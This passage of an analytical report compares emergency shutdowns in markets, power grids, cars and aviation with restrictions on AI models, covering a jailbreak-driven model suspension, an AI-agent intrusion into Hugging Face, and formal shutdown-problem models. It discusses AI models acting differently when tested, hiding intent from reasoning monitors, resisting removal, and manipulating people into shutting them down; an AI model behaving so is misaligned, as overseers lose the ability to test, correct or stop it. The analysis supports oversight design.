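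In the same model, a circuit breaker makes extremely large daily price ranges less likely, which could be a benefit. The model assumes a market without panics or badly informed traders, so it measures the harm a halt does but leaves out the main reason for having one, as the paper acknowledges.

The most useful lesson from China's rule is about how to choose a threshold. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone, which strongly suggested that the 5% threshold was too low. If the magnet effect is real, 20 is an underestimate, because traders in 2015 had no halt to fear. Records of AI incidents could mislead in a similar way if they come from years when reporting an incident could not lead to a shutdown, because companies might report fewer incidents once it could.

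### The American halts of March 2020

The model's predictions can be tested without waiting for a halt. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), reports data that support the model. The test, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, used trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. As the market got closer to a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The swings grew fastest just before the threshold. However, a market that has fallen 6% has usually had terrible news, and the effect of that news is hard to separate from the effect of the approaching halt.

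By 2020 the American thresholds were 7%, 13% and 20%. As COVID-19 spread, the market reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days. The figures below are from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

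The group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell further after every halt but never reached 13%, and that on 11 March it fell just over 6% but did not reach 7%. In 2016 an advisory committee had suggested raising the 7% threshold to 10%, partly because of what happened in China. The one person who sat on both the group and the committee agreed after March 2020 that the change was unnecessary.

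This is fairly weak evidence. The magnet effect is about selling before a halt, so a further fall after the reopening is compatible with it. Three of the four halts also began within six minutes of the market opening, after bad news overnight, and the one on 16 March began after one second, so traders had little time to rush to sell. 18 March was the only day when the market slid towards the threshold for a couple of hours. The exchanges were also judging rules they had written.

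Other studies of the same month disagree. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to trade. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the price falls appeared to speed up as the market neared the threshold. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* mostly concerns trading after the halts. It found bigger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares, and concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. They could have done so even if fear of a halt had made the preceding fall worse.

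Four halts in one crisis are too few to settle whether there is a magnet effect. The case for one looks stronger in China, where the thresholds were lower and closer together and prices normally moved more. Chen told Vereckey that the American market showed no obvious signs of breaking down in March 2020 and probably would have been fine without the halts. If so, they were false activations, although the index really had fallen 7%.

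The halts also took effect about a minute late each time in one important market, the Chicago exchange where futures on the index trade. Staff there had to halt trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime. A pause for an AI agent could be delayed in the same way if one company has to telephone another to cut off the agent's remaining tools.

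### Making the trigger harder to move

South Korea has used trading halts far more often than the United States. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when the main index falls 8% and again at 15%, and closes the market at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026, the exchange activated its tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

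Korea also has a milder mode, the sidecar, which suspends only computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes when futures prices move 5%. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that by late September it had activated 49 times on the main market in 2026, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar until the full circuit breaker activated. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) quotes critics who say that investors may rush to place orders before the suspension, and a market official who thinks that frequent use has weakened the sidecar as a safeguard. But prices might have fallen just as far without it, and an economist in the same article regards the sell-off as an overdue correction.

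Several design choices make a trigger harder for traders to influence:

- The American rule uses an index of 500 companies. The Working Group rejected triggers based on a single traded product, because a temporary imbalance of orders can move its price.
- Korea's sidecar activates only if the move in futures prices lasts a full minute, so a momentary jump is not enough.
- Hong Kong lets trading in a share continue within a limited price range for five minutes. Nobody loses the chance to sell altogether, so there should be less reason to rush.
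- *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when prices swing too violently, whatever their level. In its model this softens the magnet effect.

An AI agent that expects to lose all its access might likewise rush to finish a task, skipping checks it would otherwise have made. It would have less reason to rush if the restriction removed only its riskiest tools. In other respects the market is a poor guide, because traders near a threshold make activation more likely, while an AI company near an incident threshold would usually want to stay below it.

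### California, where sellers profited from the emergency

In 2000 and 2001 California's grid operator repeatedly declared power emergencies when its operating reserve, the spare capacity left after meeting demand, ran low. If the reserve fell below about 1.5%, the operator could order rolling blackouts. The blackouts restrained electricity customers, while companies that sold power could charge more because it was scarce. Those companies also controlled power plants and submitted the schedules the operator used to plan.

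Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, exploited both. According to *Regulator exposes potential market manipulation by Enron*, its traders exaggerated customers' demand in the schedules they sent to the grid operator. Better checks might catch a false schedule. Switching off a power plant is harder to deal with because it creates a real shortage, so even an accurate measurement will trigger the emergency.

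On 16 January 2001 an Enron trader telephoned a Las Vegas power plant and asked the staff to "come up with a reason to go down", according to the transcript in the Los Angeles Times article *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*. CFO magazine reported that the plant went offline the next day, when northern California had rolling blackouts. The tape is good evidence that the trader wanted the plant shut down, but it doesn't establish that this one plant caused the blackouts, since the whole region was short of power.

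The call became public because energy companies routinely recorded their traders' telephone lines. A publicly owned utility in Washington State obtained the tapes and published transcripts about four years after the call. The Los Angeles Times' *New Tapes Reveal More Evidence of Power Scheming by Enron* describes another tape, on which a trader coached a new employee on ways to overload California's transmission grid. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada Power's Enron case delayed* reports that Enron objected to the use of such tapes in a case before FERC, the federal energy regulator, arguing in part that it would have too little time to study them.

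Recordings can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *FERC Releases Flood of Evidence in Its Case Against Power Suppliers* quotes a trader at another company, Avista, who talked about getting others to boycott California so that people there could "sit in the dark", then added, "I shouldn't be saying this on the recorded line." Avista said he was joking and that it had withheld no power, and FERC's staff proposed to clear the company. Anyone who reads an AI model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions will have the same trouble telling a plan from idle talk. If a model can detect that it is being recorded, it may also reveal less than these traders did.

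FERC had been slow to accept that manipulation was a serious problem. By 2002 its investigation had found strong evidence that trading practices at Enron and other companies had affected prices, as U.S. Senator Jeff Bingaman said at a hearing. In March 2003 FERC's staff concluded that a real shortage and a badly designed market had made the manipulation possible, and that many of the trading strategies broke the market's existing rules. FERC then revoked Enron's right to sell power at market prices. In 2005 Congress banned manipulation of energy markets outright and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

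A law on AI shutdowns could create similar incentives. If the government shut down one company's model, its customers would probably move to rivals, and a rival might be able to provoke the incident that triggers the shutdown. Investigators would then need to ask who gained from the emergency as well as whether it was real.

<!-- Editor: the research for this section covered only stock market halts and California. The passages on Volkswagen, Germanwings and Poland, and in the California passage the reserve threshold, FERC's 2003 conclusions and the later penalties, were written from general knowledge and still need sources. -->

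### Volkswagen, where software recognised the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. In the official test, the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software checked signals such as steering, speed and how long the engine had been running. If they matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it used them much less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

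An emissions test isn't an emergency mode, but it works like a trigger because a car that fails cannot go on sale. Volkswagen, the company being restrained, wrote the software that controlled how its cars behaved during the test. This let it control the measurement without touching the laboratory's instruments, which correctly recorded what came out of the exhaust. Independence in the engineers' sense therefore has to cover both the sensor and the behaviour it observes.

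The fraud came to light through a different kind of test, done on ordinary roads. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars. The council expected diesels sold in America to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly met it.

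Volkswagen then also tried to influence the decision and the return. For more than a year it told regulators that the results had technical explanations. It recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem, but California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-detecting software.

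Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It spent much more buying back cars and compensating owners. Several employees went to prison. US regulators added tests that carmakers can't predict, and the European Union began requiring road tests of new models in September 2017.

An AI model might also behave better when it recognises a test, even if nobody programmed it to. The equivalent of a road test is evidence from ordinary use, where the model has no reason to think anyone is checking. Such evidence is harder to collect than exhaust measurements because it includes users' private conversations and companies' confidential work. Simulated use avoids that problem, but it works as a test only as long as the model can't tell it from real use.

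### Germanwings 9525, where the lock worked for the wrong person

After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted strong locks to cockpit doors. A pilot inside can accept or refuse a request to enter. The crew also have an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay, in case everyone in the cockpit is unconscious. But a pilot inside can block the code, because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal it.

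On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to be let in, then tried to break down the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Lubitz could not change the evidence that something was wrong, and the captain, the passengers and the air traffic controllers could all tell. But he controlled the cockpit door lock, so they could not use what they knew to stop him. Within two days, investigators learned what had happened from the cockpit voice recorder, which he could not reach.

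The risk had been visible since November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed the aircraft in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Investigators published their first findings that December. The locked cockpit door was still a reasonable defence against hijackers. Any override that reliably lets the captain in also lets in an attacker who can impersonate or threaten the captain. The French investigators recognised this and did not recommend a change to the lock.

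Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already required. A flight attendant would take a pilot's place whenever one left. In 2016 the agency let each airline decide whether to keep the rule after assessing the risks. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped it in 2017, arguing that it made the cockpit door open more often and at more predictable times, which could help a hijacker. A flight attendant also probably could not stop a determined pilot.

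Later European rules concentrated on the pilots, requiring a support programme for them and a psychological assessment before an airline hires them. Lubitz had hidden his illness from his employer, and a doctor had referred him to a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash.

Security for AI systems involves the same conflict. A developer worried about forged shutdown orders might make its system refuse any command the system can't verify. If the AI model did the verifying, it would be in Lubitz's position and could refuse a genuine order, so the check would have to run on equipment the model can't control. A second person in the control room would help only if they could tell what was happening and had the power to act.

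### False signals from outside

Someone whom an emergency mode does not restrain may also trigger it. In August 2023, people sent false stop signals by radio to trains in Poland. About 20 trains stopped near Szczecin one evening, and more stopped elsewhere over the following days. Nobody was hurt. The police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. The railway was already planning to replace the radio system with a more secure one.

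Stopping the trains was right, since a driver who ignored a genuine signal might cause a collision, while obeying a false one mostly caused delays. An AI service that hospitals depend on would need stronger proof that an order was real.

### Why these parties were easier to restrain than AI might be

All of these parties were people, or software working as people had designed it. Their motives were mostly easy to understand, and investigators could question witnesses. Enron's trader needed help from someone at the plant, so there was a telephone call to record. A single AI system might not need to ask anyone. Volkswagen's software followed rules that engineers had written, so experts could eventually find those rules in the code. Nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, so there may be no such rule to find.

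The record includes only cases that somebody discovered, so it may leave out more careful cheating. Volkswagen's deception lasted about six years and ended because a research group happened to test the affected cars.

Governments could punish or regulate nearly all of the restrained parties in these cases. Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to federal crimes, Volkswagen paid billions, and regulators could quickly rewrite the rules of a stock market. A government can also fine an AI company whose model evades a restriction, which gives the company a reason to build better safeguards, but it has no comparable way to deter the model. Deterrence also fails with people who don't fear the punishment, such as a pilot who intended to die.

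## What happened when AI services were restricted or stopped

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an order backed by the threat of punishment. Anthropic responded within five hours by taking its two newest models offline for every customer in the world. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

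### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. It sold Fable to the general public with strong restrictions on hacking and biology, and offered Mythos, with fewer restrictions, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable and found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

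| Date and Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos again |
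| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable returns to the public |

Fable had been on sale for less than four days, and it was then unavailable for about 18.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a deadline and no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. If the 1 p.m. call was the first warning, Anthropic had little chance of fixing the jailbreak by the deadline, because its eventual fix took about two weeks.

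### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. It applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

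The restriction went further than the order because Anthropic had no control that matched the order's terms. A power company has the same problem if it needs to cut off one house but can only switch off the whole street. Lawmakers could avoid this by deciding in advance which distinctions an order may make, such as by country or type of task, and requiring companies to build controls for them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed a month later, would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that doesn't help enforce an order covering foreigners if nobody knows which accounts are theirs.

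The order also cut off people who were using the models for defence. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Texas made a similar mistake in 2021 when it cut power to the compressors that supplied gas to its power stations.

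### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave more than one reason. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, emphasised the jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks claimed that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026).

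Anthropic's attitude seems to have been part of the trigger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. A refusal to fix a danger is relevant because the danger will then last. But officials annoyed with a company may also judge its product more dangerous than they otherwise would, and relations were already bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

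Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

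Anyone with Amazon's report can check these claims. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her, so her view may not be typical of experts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though it isn't clear how many had seen the report.

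The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and said the law didn't require one.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to issue the order. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, since a user who queries a model over the internet never receives the model itself, and the export rules have generally not covered services of this kind. It also points out that the regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The company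 Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

### Was it a false activation?

A jailbreak did exist, but that alone is a poor reason to suspend a model. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, and many security experts think the same is true of all current models. If any jailbreak were enough, the government would have to suspend every frontier model. The amount of harm a jailbreak makes possible is a better test, and on the public evidence this one made very little harm possible.

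Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that customers may use the next version of its model to find software flaws, which is most of what the June jailbreak unlocked. They still may not use it to write code that exploits those flaws. This is some further evidence on whether the government was wrong in June, though not proof that it was, because Anthropic was deciding about its own product. But a company that had just lost its main product for 18 days would probably not have taken this risk without some confidence that officials would accept it.

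The foreign intelligence risk is a separate matter. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan describe, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Cutting off one customer is a much narrower remedy than withdrawing both models, and it was possible for Mythos because Anthropic knew its users by name.

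A correct decision can still turn out to be unnecessary, so it helps to ask what officials could reasonably have believed at the time. Suppose that on the first evening they saw a 10% chance that the jailbreak gave attackers Mythos's full hacking skills. By the formula for balancing false and missed trips, a suspension was worthwhile if missing a real emergency would do more than nine times as much harm as suspending the models needlessly. If tests then lowered the chance to 1%, missing the emergency would have to do more than 99 times as much harm. The harm from the suspension also grew every day. The order is therefore easier to defend for the first weekend than for the third week.

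Cutting off Fable looks like a false activation that lasted too long. Mythos is harder to judge because the government may have had secret evidence about who was using it.

### How the return terms emerged

While the order was in force, the Commerce Department had not publicly explained what would end it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which are probably impossible to build. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that if this could not be done, the dispute might come down to a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", a condition that cannot be measured.

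The models came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to listed organisations and to its own foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials cared most about who had access, because they could check a list of named organisations. It would be odd if the main danger was a jailbreak, because Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable.

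Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

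Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts. Because that figure covers only one technique, it is little evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the public had to wait for the new ones.

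The company's other promises included early government access to future models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and much of it may be useful, but it has little to do with one jailbreak. An official who can keep a product offline without stating the conditions for its return can ask for almost anything in exchange for restoring it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the same bargaining power, because it has no test for lifting an order.

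### Falling back to a weaker model

Fable already had a much milder emergency mode before the government intervened. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check each request and reply. If they detect something related to hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable by training another model on its answers, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead. Anthropic tells users whenever this happens. Each restriction applies only to that response, so nobody has to decide when to restore normal service.

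Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. They block clearly dangerous requests, the many ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers will therefore usually get an answer only to a request in that margin. Anthropic thinks this is what happened in June.

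At launch the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and nearly all of those triggers were probably false alarms. If one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and the classifiers catch every one but trigger in 5% of sessions, only one trigger in 500 is justified. That would be far too many false alarms for a mode that shuts down the whole service, but it may be acceptable here because the user still gets an answer from a good model.

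Users who asked about biology were blocked more often. In a small test on the website seconds0, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions put to Fable, including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test included far more biology than most people ask about, so the result doesn't contradict the 5% figure. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

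Anthropic has adjusted the classifiers several times since:

- The safeguard it added to end the June suspension flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
- In August it rewrote the biology rules, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.
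- With Fable 5.1, it told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the hacking safeguards.

Some of that last improvement came from changing the rule. Once Anthropic allowed users to look for software flaws, the classifiers no longer had to block those requests, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifiers had become no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic still keeps a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than it would like, and the model's hacking safeguards trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

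These figures all concern false activations. Users complain about those, but someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, so nobody outside the company can tell how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic initially kept all traffic with Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to look for attacks that its classifiers had missed. It has since exempted eligible business customers using Fable until a new system that stores the data on the customer's side is ready. The exemption protects confidential work but leaves less evidence of harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

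Anthropic also tried a restriction, hidden from users, on requests about developing frontier AI models. After complaints, it made the restriction visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Anthropic explained that a visible restriction is easier to get around, so the classifier has to block more harmless requests to stay effective. Companies that monitor AI agents will face the same choice between hidden and visible restrictions, because an agent that can see each time it triggers a restriction can learn where the limit is.

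### An attack that the victim stopped

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff detected the intrusion largely with the company's own AI tools. The company later found that the hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. This timeline suggests that the agents had been active for about two days before anyone at Hugging Face noticed.

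In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems. But Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible when it went public on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own only about ten days after the intrusion. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's team noticed that something was wrong before it knew where the models had gone.

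A government kill switch would have been of little use during those days, because officials would not have known which company to give the order to. Hugging Face could act without that information, since it only had to remove the intruder from its own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later deactivated the more capable of the models, an internal prototype, then encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. Encrypting the file instead of deleting it preserves the evidence, but someone may later have to decide whether to switch the model on again.

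### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A car parked at the kerb clearly meets the definition. A car stopped in the middle of a junction is also stable, but it blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it.

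On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across a third of the city. Many robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions. Waymo, which had about 1,000 cars in the city, suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dead lights on the day of the power cut. But the power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. The same event therefore made the cars need more help and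 made that help harder to get, which is a common-cause failure. An AI agent that pauses to ask a person for approval could get stuck in the same way during a crisis, when thousands of other agents are asking too.

Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, cited the event as a reason to add a minimum standard to the definition of the minimal risk condition, a change he had wanted for four years. California's new rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars and require any car already inside to leave, which a car that can only stop could not do.

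### A fix that did not hold

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with freeway construction zones. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and later recalled their software after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The cars were to stay off freeways until their software was updated. They began returning in July, first in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

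Three more Waymo cars then entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and separately a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban became public six days later. It will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The cars still drive on ordinary streets.

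The DMV's order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Fable restriction also went further than the order behind it, but there was a better reason here, since cars with the same software would presumably make the same mistake in other states.

The return condition is sensible but leaves a lot to the DMV's judgement. Waymo has already corrected the problem once, so the DMV should give little weight to a second software update on its own. It should also give little weight to weeks without an incident, since the cars are not on freeways. Tests at real or staged construction zones, with a human driver ready to take over, would be more convincing, especially if they included kinds of closure the engineers had not used when writing the fix.

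### Resistance came from people

None of these restrictions depended on evidence that an AI system had resisted control. The government suspended Fable and Mythos because it feared what people might do with them, and Fable's classifiers respond to what users ask for. The California incident with the highway patrol comes closer to such evidence, because the car did not comply when people tried to hold it back. But it is more likely that the car's software failed to interpret a police roadblock than that it was resisting control.

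It is less clear whether the agents resisted in the July attack. Defenders took two days to remove OpenAI's agents from Hugging Face. The agents may have worked around some of the early attempts to remove them, or the defenders may have needed that long to find every part of the intrusion. It would be unwise to count the case as evidence that AI agents don't resist.

People resisted the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive telephoned officials, its engineers flew to Washington, security experts signed a letter and one company sued. Users have also campaigned against the retirement of models they liked. An AI system trying to stay in service might not need to interfere with its off switch if enough people argued for keeping it on.

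The June suspension shows that a company can withdraw a popular model worldwide in an evening. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence that this would work reliably, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a method that works only 5% of the time. The attempt was also easy, because the model was running on known servers and nothing suggests that it tried to avoid the shutdown. The shutdown came nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. At their average rate, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have carried out more than 1,000 actions in that time.

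The list of cases is probably also incomplete. The Commerce Department sends letters like the one to Anthropic privately, and the public learned of this one because hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. A restriction on a model that only a few companies used might have stayed secret.

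## Formal models of a system that can affect its own off switch

A system that earns points for delivering parcels earns no more once someone turns it off, so a shutdown reduces the total it can earn, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. The same problem arises with almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Researchers have used mathematical models to study what such a system would do if it could affect its off switch, and whether a different goal would remove the problem. In these models, a system "prefers" an outcome if it would choose it over the alternative, whether or not it has feelings about either.

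*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a system as *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, it lets them change it or turn it off and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. Finally, it makes sure that it and any new systems it builds can still be turned off.

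Researchers disagree about how many goals would give a system a reason to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system may have several goals, and that some, such as respect for people's wishes, count against resisting. Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. If so, goals that favour continuing to run can greatly outnumber goals that favour stopping when the system faces a new situation. Thorstad objects that, on the same assumption, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, and that current models generalise better than that.

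### Paying a system to stop

Soares and colleagues proved that an obvious remedy, giving the system points for shutting down when someone presses the button, gives it a reason to prevent the press if the points are too few and a reason to cause one if they are too many.

Suppose a system gets 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its off button. The system can leave the button alone, or it can interfere to lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. The effort of interfering takes 10 points off its score if it keeps running.

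| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **83** | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

In this example, the system leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 77.5 and 102.5 points. The fewer points the system loses by interfering, the narrower that range becomes.

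The case in the last row may be the most dangerous, because a system that wants to be shut down but can't reach its own button could do something harmful so that people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless defends building systems with this goal. It argues that such a system would press its own button if it escaped control, which would make the goal a tripwire for dangerous abilities, and that the risk of manipulation is not so serious. That seems right if the button is easy to reach, but if engineers have put it out of the system's reach, as independence requires, provoking people may be the easiest way for the system to get shut down.

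### Making the system indifferent

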